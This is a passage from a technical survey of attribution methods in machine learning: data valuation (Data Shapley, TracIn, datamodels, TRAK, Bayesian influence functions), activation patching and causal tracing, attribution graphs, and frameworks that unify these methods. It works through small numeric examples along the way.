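φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. This is Shapley's own formula. Ruoxi Jia and colleagues applied it to data in the same year, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both groups as pioneers.

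Suppose a lender has three loan records: A, a copy of A, and B. Without any data, its model is right 50% of the time. Adding A or its copy raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, adding the other as well makes no difference, and adding B raises it by 10. Leave-one-out gives A and its copy zero, because removing either leaves the other. Data Shapley gives each record 10 points, for a total of 30, the whole gain. Without the copy, A's value would have been 20, so a stranger could halve your record's value by uploading a copy. Ghorbani and Zou stress that a record's value depends on the rest of the data, the learning algorithm and the measure of performance, and they don't propose paying people exactly these amounts.

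An exact calculation means training a model on every subset. With 1,000 patients, that would take about 10³⁰¹ training runs. Ghorbani and Zou offer two approximations:

- **Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley** adds the examples in a random order and retrains after each one. Once the model performs about as well as it does with all the data, the remaining examples get zero for that order. The final values are averages over many orders.
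- **Gradient Shapley** goes through the data once per random order and updates the model on one example at a time. Each example gets the change in performance that follows its own update.

They tested the values on three datasets with deliberately mislabeled examples. Checking the lowest-valued examples first found the errors soonest, while leave-one-out was no better than random checking for two of the three models. They also trained a skin lesion classifier on 1,155 pictures from a web search. Dropping the pictures with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised its accuracy on expert-labeled images from 29.6% to 37.8%.

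Rankings of individual records are less dependable. One record among thousands often changes a model's performance by less than the difference between two runs on identical data. In 2022 Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia reported that this noise can make the rankings from both Data Shapley and leave-one-out inconsistent between runs. They recommended the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, which gives every subset equal weight. The noise probably does little harm when we only want to find badly mislabeled examples, but it matters a good deal when we want to pay one patient more than another.

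### Crediting each training step

Gradient Shapley gives an example credit for what its own update achieved. TracIn applies a similar idea to the run that actually produced the model. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, measure how much the loss on a test example z′ falls at each step that uses the training example z, and add up these changes. (Other papers cite the first author as Pruthi.)

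The scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in test loss, so they satisfy completeness, with the untrained model as the baseline. Garima and colleagues say the fundamental theorem of calculus inspired them. One of them, Mukund Sundararajan, had also worked on integrated gradients, which adds up slopes between two inputs in much the same way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls TracIn "the Integrated Gradients for training sample attribution".

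We can illustrate the method with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the previous section, taken in the order 10, 3, 2, 1. The estimate θ starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway to the next number. The test example is 3, with loss ½(3 − θ)².

| Training example | θ after the step | Test loss after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 4.5 | |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
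| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The scores add up to 4, which is the fall from 4.5 to 0.5. In this order, 10 appears to be the most helpful example. In the order 1, 2, 3, 10, it scores −4.3 and is the only harmful one.

Nobody knows during training which predictions will later need explaining, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved along the way:

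TracInCP(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z′, θₖ),

where θₖ is checkpoint k and ηₖ is the size of the training steps around it. A positive product means that a step to reduce the loss on z also reduces the loss on z′. This takes one gradient per example at each checkpoint and needs no retraining or Hessian. It also ignores the order of the examples, which Garima and colleagues consider an improvement in a sense, since another run would use another order.

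These approximations have drawbacks. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume that each training step uses a single example, because networks normally train on batches. TracIn handles a batch by crediting each example with the part of the step that came from its own gradient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only some checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

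A more basic limitation is that TracIn doesn't estimate what would have happened without an example. If we skip 10 in the run above, θ ends at 1.375 and the test loss at 1.32. So 10 lowered the final loss by 0.82, not 2.5, because later steps undid much of its effect. Garima and colleagues defend their choice by noting that leave-one-out gives no credit to duplicated examples.

The TracIn paper also compared the method with influence functions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after mislabeling 10% of the training images. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking of those images contained more than 80% of the mislabeled ones, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. The result is useful for cleaning data, but the experiment, like Koh and Liang's with spam, doesn't test predictions about retraining.

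### Fitting a surrogate to training itself

Ilyas and colleagues learned to predict the results of retraining from examples of retraining. For one test input, their datamodel is

g(S′) = w₀ + Σ wᵢ,

where the sum runs over the examples in the training subset S′. To find the weights, they train many networks on random subsets, record each network's output for the test input, and fit the sum with the lasso. The weight wᵢ is then the attribution to example i.

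Ilyas and colleagues present datamodels as a form of surrogate modeling, which they call a classic technique. The method closely resembles LIME, except that each sample requires training a new model instead of running a finished one. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train them all in about a week. They used the same networks for every test image.

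On new random halves, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the average outputs of retrained networks. A high correlation is easier to reach here because the figure pools thousands of test images, some of which are easy whatever the training data. More impressively, the datamodels also predicted the effects of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full dataset, with a correlation of 0.96. They estimated that, for a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen for that test image would make the network's prediction wrong. The best rival method's estimate was more than 600. Ilyas's team checked 300 of these test images by retraining networks without the chosen training images, and over 90% of the predictions became wrong.

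Datamodels have a causal interpretation that doesn't require a causal diagram. Training subsets are chosen at random, so nothing can confound the comparison between networks that saw an example and networks that didn't. Ilyas and colleagues note that the difference between these two groups is known in causal inference as the average treatment effect. They prove that, with half-size subsets and no lasso penalty, datamodel weights approach a rescaled version of this effect as the number of trained models grows.

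The effect still depends on the size of the subsets. Of the six possible pairs of our four numbers, the three that include 10 have means that average 6, and the other three have means that average 2, a difference of 4. Yet removing 10 from the full set lowers the mean by only 2, because each number counts for less in a larger set. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets are better for finding the effects of large groups of similar examples, while large subsets are better for finding predictions that depend on just a few examples.

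### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the same idea into a test for any method of data attribution. Their linear datamodeling score, or LDS, works as follows:

1. Choose 100 random halves of the training data and train five networks on each.
2. For a test example, average the outputs of the five networks to get one actual output per half.
3. Get a predicted output for each half by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
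4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 test examples and average the correlations.

A score of 1 would mean the method ranked the halves perfectly. Even the best method will probably score lower on a neural network, because averaging five runs doesn't remove all the randomness of training.

The LDS doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence function gives scores of −3, −2, −1 and 6. Adding these up for each pair ranks the six pairs correctly, so the LDS is 1, even though the same scores underestimated the effect of removing 10 by a quarter. The test also removes a random half of the data, which is quite different from removing one photographer's work. The LDS favors datamodels, because their weights are fitted to predict what it measures.

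### TRAK

Park and colleagues wanted predictions as good as those of datamodels from far fewer trained networks. Their method, TRAK, replaces the network with a model for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula:

1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. Training then looks like logistic regression, with each example's gradient as its list of features.
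2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it from millions of numbers to a few thousand. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Apply a simplified version of the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several networks trained on random subsets.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

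For a single network, step 3 gives training example i the score

τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ).

Here φ(z) and φᵢ are the shrunken gradients for the test example and training example i, Φ contains the shrunken gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to example i's correct label. A training example the network fits almost perfectly therefore gets little credit.

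TRAK is still related to influence functions. Park and colleagues point out that we can also derive this formula from Koh and Liang's with a standard approximation to the Hessian.

On average, TRAK matched the LDS of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did much better than TracIn and influence functions in the same tests. On CIFAR-10, Park's team also compared each method's scores directly with the nonzero datamodel weights.

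| Method | Rank correlation with datamodel weights |
|---|---|
| TRAK, 100 networks | 0.26 |
| TRAK, 20 networks | 0.19 |
| Influence functions | 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.00 |
| Random scores | −0.03 |

TRAK is well ahead, but 0.26 is still low. Two methods can evidently predict the effect of removing half the data about equally well and still disagree about which examples deserve the credit. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify the ten most important examples.

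*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK's leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. The linear approximation adds a lot, but it still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Projecting the gradients to too few dimensions can destroy this separation. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas large neural networks often have more.

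### Differentiating through the training run

Another way to approximate retraining is to treat the whole run as one long calculation and differentiate its result with respect to an example's weight, which researchers call unrolling. For parameters θ_T at the end of training, the derivative for example z is

−Σₜ ηₜ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ),

where the sum runs over the steps t that use z, and H is the Hessian of the loss at each later step. The product in the middle describes how later training amplifies or wears away the effect of step t.

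In our run, the number 10 first moved θ by 5. Each of the three later steps halved what was left of that move, so its effect at the end is 5/8, or 0.625. This is exactly the difference between finishing at 2 and finishing at 1.375. (The answer is exact only because this example is so simple.)

For a real network, the calculation needs the parameters from every step. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the work by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the curvature as constant within each. Zhu and Cangelosi describe it as a hybrid of unrolling and influence functions that is more accurate when training has no single solution or has several stages.

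In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run. MAGIC holds the random choices in training fixed and predicts how that particular run would have changed if the data had been different. This removes the noise that affects the other methods, but the calculation has to go back through the whole run for each output we want to explain. Its predictions also apply more narrowly than a datamodel's, since another run on the same data might have responded differently.

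### Watching losses move together

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with an idea from Bayesian statistics. They consider many sets of parameters near the trained ones, with those that fit the training data well counting for more. The influence of training example i on a test loss is then

BIF = −Cov(Lᵢ(θ), L_test(θ)),

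where Cov is the covariance over these nearby models. If two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to one example should lower the loss on the other.

We can check this on the mean of our four numbers by replacing the test loss with θ. In the Bayesian version, θ follows a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1/4. The covariance between θ and the loss on 10 is −1.5, so the method predicts that removing 10 lowers the mean by 1.5, as the influence function did.

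Kreer's team continue training from the finished model with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. At each sampled point, they record the loss on every example of interest. This requires forward passes through the network but no Hessian. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse's team used, becomes more efficient when there are many predictions to explain, because it does its compute-intensive preparation only once. Kreer's Bayesian method suits a few predictions, or scores for single tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

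On a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". These links are plausible, but they don't show that the model learned about one piece of text from the other. Kreer and colleagues also report that the method matched the best influence-function approximations in their retraining experiments. The score's definition includes the strength of the pull, which they acknowledge they have no rigorous way to choose.

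### How much could the ranking change?

In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) ask whether a small change to the training data could reverse the order of two examples in TRAK's ranking. They calculate a guaranteed range for each score. With ordinary distances between examples, the ranges for a CIFAR-10 network were too wide to guarantee the order of any pair. With distances scaled to the variation in the network's features, the ranges guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs.

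The improvement comes largely from a different definition of a small change, so it doesn't show that 68.7% of the ranking would survive any slight edit to the data. The guarantee also relies on TRAK's linear approximation around one trained network, and a retrained network could be quite different.

### Which text taught a language model a fact?

Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 300 million parameters on short texts, then tried to find the texts from which it had learned new facts. The benchmark they used counted the texts that state each fact as the correct answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09, while BM25, a standard search method that matches words and doesn't use the model, scored 0.77.

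They then removed the texts each approach had selected and fine-tuned the model again. Removing the texts TRAK selected reduced accuracy on the facts by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's and 12% for the benchmark's answers. So the texts that state a fact were often not the ones the model needed to learn it. Park and colleagues suggest that a model might combine facts from several texts or pick up a pattern of wording. For example, it might use a sentence about Bulgarians to learn to call a person from Korea "Korean".

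In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues studied pretraining itself, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. BM25 was again better than their gradient-based method at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that affected the model's answers. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

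## How did causal mediation analysis come to be used inside neural networks?

The main methods of component attribution, which scores a model's internal parts, came from causal inference. Epidemiologists wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl turned their question into a set of formulas, which Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020.

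### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves make clots more likely. It could therefore raise the risk directly and lower it indirectly, so a study of the total effect might find no effect. Pregnancy is a mediator, a variable that the treatment affects and that in turn affects the outcome.

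The usual way to isolate a direct effect was to adjust for the mediator. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that this can give biased answers. It also showed that randomizing the treatment isn't enough to separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's "pure direct effect" and renamed it the natural direct effect.

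Suppose a treatment changes from x* to x. Let M(x) be the value the mediator takes under treatment x, and let Y(x, m) be the outcome when we set the treatment to x and the mediator to m. Pearl's definitions are then:

- **Total effect:** Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)).
- **Natural direct effect:** Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)). We apply the treatment but keep the mediator at the value it would have had without it.
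- **Natural indirect effect:** Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)). We withhold the treatment but give the mediator the value it would have had with it.

For a whole population, we average these differences over everybody in it.

As an example, take y = x + 2m + x·m, where m = x, and let x go from 0 to 1.

| x | m | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

The total effect is 4, the natural direct effect is 1 and the natural indirect effect is 2. The remaining point comes from the term x·m, which belongs to neither effect because it stays at zero unless x and m both change. The two shared points in the loan example arose in the same way.

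Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. If x goes back from 1 to 0 while m stays at 1, y falls from 4 to 2, so the reverse direct effect is −2. The indirect effect is 2, so the total effect is 2 − (−2) = 4. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

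An interaction between treatment and mediator can also account for the whole effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when she is on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug cures her, but its natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug she would take no aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural indirect effect is zero too.

To measure a natural direct effect on a patient, we would have to give her the drug together with the amount of aspirin she would have taken without it, but we can't observe that amount once she is on the drug. With a neural network, we can record the mediator's value in one run and write it into another.

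### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues cite Robins and Greenland, Pearl, and Holland. They note that Holland's fundamental problem doesn't arise for a model they can rerun. They studied GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

When the prompt was "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. A neuron's indirect effect is the proportional change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the neuron is given the value it had when the prompt said "man".

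The experiment used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, the average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 for the same network with random weights. Setting 4% of the neurons to their new values was enough to match the total effect. More than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings, which turn each word into numbers, or in the first layer after them.

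They also studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how much it draws on each earlier word. They took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by either "was caring" or "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". Changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Many of the other 134 also made a difference, by reducing the effect.

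The heads' separate indirect effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect. The neurons' separate effects added up to only 4, although changing them all together had an effect of 112. Nearly all of their effect therefore came from interactions, like the leftover point in our example, and a list of scores for single neurons would miss those interactions.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* describes these as gender bias effects, but it partly measures ordinary grammar. A model with no stereotype about nurses would give "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", a ratio of 1. If replacing "nurse" with "man" still raised the ratio to 13.1, the total effect would be about 12. The neurons with the largest effects may therefore include some that the model needs in order to follow "man" with "he".

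### Activation patching and causal tracing

Copying an internal value from one run into another is now usually called activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, list causal mediation analysis, causal tracing and interchange interventions as earlier names for the technique. They write it with Pearl's do-notation to emphasize that it is a causal intervention.

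The best-known use is by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who wanted to find where a language model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". Save all its internal values, and record the probability P of the right answer.
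2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and let the model continue. The probability of "Seattle" falls to P*.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but at one word and one layer, replace the model's internal state with the one from the clean run. Everything after that point proceeds as usual. Record the new probability.

The total effect is P − P*. The indirect effect of a state is the probability after restoring that state, minus P*. This is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the corrupted prompt as x* and the clean prompt as x.

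Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states was most effective in two places. The first was the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The second, a new discovery, was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 of the 18.6 points.

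Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored states in the early layers while holding later MLPs at their corrupted values. The early states then lost their effect. They credit this test to Pearl's 2001 paper, which defined effects along chosen paths.

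"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject of a prompt. To test this, the paper introduced ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard benchmark, ROME worked about as well as other editing methods. This result supports the paper's theory only if editing works better in the layers where causal tracing finds larger effects, which other researchers later checked.

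### Testing what a component represents

A patch measures how much a component matters but doesn't show what it represents. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested what components represent by writing a hypothesis about the network as a small causal model, then checking whether interventions on the causal model and the network give the same results.

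Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and we think a certain group of neurons holds the partial sum a + b. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save those neurons' values. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace those neurons' values with the saved ones. If we're right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the small causal model, which computes a + b and then adds c, is an abstraction of the network.

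Geiger's team applied this to networks that judge how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another. They focused on pairs of examples for which the intervention should change the answer, because a group of neurons that did nothing would pass the test on the other pairs. A follow-up paper, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), describes a way to train networks to have a chosen causal structure and says that its interventions correspond closely to Pearl's do-operator.

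### Estimating patches with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, and a large model can have billions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component has the value a in one run and a + δ in another, and F is the output we care about, then

true effect: Δ = F(a + δ) − F(a)

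estimate: Δ̂ = ∇F(a) · δ,

where ∇F(a) is the slope of the output with respect to the component. This is gradient times input, with the change δ in place of the input. János Kramár and colleagues, in *AtP* (2024), credit the idea to papers from 2016 and 2017 and to a 2022 proposal by Neel Nanda.

Attribution patching also shares the gradient's problem with saturation. If the slope at the starting point is zero, the estimate is zero too, no matter how large the real effect is. This can happen with attention weights that are close to their limits.

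Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patches on a small model that completes code documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were typically about twice as large. The researchers also used the estimates to find circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. The connections they picked out matched circuits people had found by hand better overall than those chosen by an existing method based on real patching, evidently because ranking connections takes less precision than measuring their effects. They acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are imperfect too, and they recommend using attribution patching to narrow the search before switching to real patches.

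Recent work has concentrated on the error:

- *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of it comes from the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component. One Hessian–vector product is enough to calculate this term, as in Koh and Liang's work on influence functions.
- *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the error. Their errors are similar from one set of prompts to another, so a few real patches can show how to correct them.
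- *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) takes the slope halfway between the two values instead of at the starting point, and finds that this is close to the true effect at the position where the model produces its answer. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along the whole line, would go one step further.

### Attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so even an accurate score for it can be hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who work at the AI company Anthropic, replaced the MLPs with a part that they had trained to imitate them, called a cross-layer transcoder. It contains up to 30 million units called features. Only a small fraction of them are active on any word, and many correspond to something a person can recognize. (These features are parts of the model, unlike the input features in earlier sections.)

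Their largest replacement for a model with 18 layers chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. To explain one prompt, they made a local version of the replacement that matches the original exactly on that prompt. It corrects the transcoder's errors and keeps the attention patterns fixed at their original values.

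With those patterns fixed, each feature's effect on the next is linear. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation times the slope of the second feature's input with respect to that activation. This is gradient times input again. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, so completeness holds at every step. An attribution graph shows the most important connections. For example, the model completed a prompt ending in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths to that output, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through features that promote the word's first letter.

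The replacement model resembles TREPAN's decision tree, which also imitated a whole network and agreed with it only some of the time. The local version resembles LIME, since it describes the network's behavior on one input. Ameisen and colleagues say they extended a method by Dunefsky and colleagues, so neither resemblance is a documented line of descent.

Rudin's objection to surrogates applies here too. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement model can match the original's output while using different mechanisms. They therefore changed the activity of features in the original model and found that the effects generally agreed with the graph, with some deviations. The corrections are harder to deal with, because the graph shows their effects but not what caused them.

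The graphs also left out why attention moved information from one word to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to explain attention patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs, researchers at Anthropic and several other organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work.

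### The choice of corruption

Holland insisted that an effect is always relative to an alternative, and a patch's effect is relative to the corrupted prompt. Suppose we corrupt the prompt by replacing "The Space Needle" with "The Eiffel Tower" instead of adding noise. A component that only records that the subject is a landmark would have the same value in both runs, so patching it would do nothing. With noise, patching the same component could have a large effect.

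The mediator's score also depends on the direction of the patch. In the example y = x + 2m + x·m, restoring m in the corrupted run raises y from 0 to 2, while corrupting m in the clean run lowers y from 4 to 1. The mediator scores 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, which includes the interaction.

Meng and colleagues report that their results held up under different noise settings. But noise can produce internal values that no real text would, which is the same problem that LIME's gray patches have. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by copying values only from real prompts. No single corruption suits every purpose, however. Replacing one landmark with another shows which components distinguish the two, but finding out how the model recognizes landmarks at all requires a different comparison.

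### When other components take over

If two components can each do a job alone, removing only one has no effect, which is the same problem as with Suzy and Billy's rocks. Later layers can also change what they do to compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Restoring components can reveal duplicates that removal misses. With the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) from earlier, removing either feature at (1, 1) changes nothing, but restoring either at (0, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, so both get credit. Restoration doesn't fully solve the problem of compensation, because a patch may cause other components to behave differently. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of such side effects as one of the assumptions activation patching depends on, and argues that researchers should state these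 assumptions when they make causal claims.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best at the layers where causal tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

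This could be partly because ROME nearly always works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But other editing methods gave similar results. Even when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject, which is very close to what causal tracing does, the tracing effect accounted for only an extra 3% of the variation.

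Causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can override that information, so Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

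*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that some ways of locating facts do help with editing. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. Edits to the lookup components were more robust. Edits to the other components could fail when a question called for a different format, and further training could undo them. This is a good answer to the claim that localization is useless for editing, but it doesn't justify using tracing effects to choose a layer.

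### Several explanations for one behavior

We can measure the effect of a particular patch by running the model. It is harder to tell whether these measurements single out one explanation of how the network works. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could determine it, and Pearl's back-door criterion is a test of this for causal effects. Researchers now ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable too.

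In 2025 Méloux and colleagues trained networks on toy tasks, small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior and one circuit could have several interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for the same problem in language models from three families. It tested every subset of the groups of neurons researchers would normally report as the explanation of an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

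*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead fish, explains how this can happen. If two pathways can each produce the output, two circuits that each contain only one of them will both pass a test of whether they reproduce the behavior. The paper shows that in this case, intervening on single components as well can distinguish the two circuits. It suggests that causal abstraction might help by treating both pathways as one variable, but adds that current ways of measuring abstractions still don't identify a unique explanation.

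Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit always has more than one interpretation, because we can describe it in more or less detail. Two descriptions of the same adding machine, one in terms of numbers and one in terms of digits, don't contradict each other.

A more serious problem for causal abstraction is deciding how to read information from neurons. To say that a group of neurons represents a + b, we need a rule for reading a + b from their values. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), if we allow any rule, however complicated, causal abstraction becomes vacuous, because the rule can perform computation that we then attribute to the network. Allowing only simple rules, such as weighted sums, prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information in a simple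 form. If they don't, the test could reject a correct hypothesis.

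## Are these methods one calculation applied to different objects?

Attribution patching is gradient times input, calculated for a neuron instead of a pixel, and datamodels work much like LIME with training examples in place of words. Because of similarities like these, several research groups have looked for a single framework that covers many attribution methods. Their frameworks explain fairly well why methods agree or disagree about features, but they are less convincing when they try to cover features, training examples and components together, because removing each of these means something different.

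### Twenty-six ways to remove a feature

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 existing methods by three choices:

- **How the method removes features.** Occlusion puts a fixed value in their place, while Kernel SHAP averages over values from the data.
- **Which output it examines.** LIME looks at one prediction, and permutation importance looks at the error over a whole dataset.
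- **How it summarizes the results.** Occlusion removes each feature once, and SHAP averages over many coalitions.

Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert's team created more than 60 new methods this way.

Their most useful result for our purposes concerns the third choice. LIME fits an additive surrogate to the model's outputs for lists of present and absent features. Covert and colleagues show that, without LIME's penalty for complexity, the weights on the lists determine which scores come out:

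- If only the full list and the lists with one feature missing count, the surrogate's coefficients are the occlusion scores.
- If only the empty list and the lists with one feature present count, each coefficient is the gain from adding that feature alone.
- If all lists count equally, the coefficients are Banzhaf values.
- With the Shapley kernel, they are Shapley values.

For the loan applicant, the first rule leaves three lists and three unknowns, so the surrogate g = −2 + 4·z₁ + 3·z₂ fits those lists exactly. Its coefficients, 4 and 3, are the drops we got by switching off each feature in turn. Equal weights give 3 and 2, the same as the Shapley values. Banzhaf and Shapley values always agree when there are two features, but they can differ when there are more. If a model's score is 6 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature's Shapley value is 2 and its Banzhaf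 value is 1.5.

Only the Shapley case was already known in machine learning. RISE scores a pixel by the model's average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. Covert's team also noticed that this is half of the calculation for a Banzhaf value, although game theory didn't motivate RISE. They conclude that research on explanation has often borrowed or reinvented ideas from game theory.

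### Explanation as local approximation

A gradient doesn't remove anything, so Covert's framework leaves out gradient methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, include several of them by treating an explanation as a simple function g that stays close to the model f near an input x₀. They choose g to minimize

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. With linear g, they derive eight methods:

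- Adding random noise to the features gives SmoothGrad if ℓ compares slopes, and a continuous version of LIME called C-LIME if it compares outputs. As the noise shrinks to nothing, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient.
- Multiplying the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, and comparing slopes, gives integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. If the number stays close to 1, the result is gradient times input.
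- Switching features on and off at random, and comparing outputs, gives LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion, depending on how often each combination comes up.

In the slope cases, a linear function with constant slopes w approximates a model whose slopes vary from point to point. The w with the smallest average squared distance from the model's slopes is their mean. SmoothGrad is this mean, taken over noisy copies of the input.

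The other cases depend more on the framework's flexibility. Han and colleagues say the equivalence for LIME and Kernel SHAP holds mostly by definition. Occlusion fits only if g predicts the drop in the output instead of the output itself.

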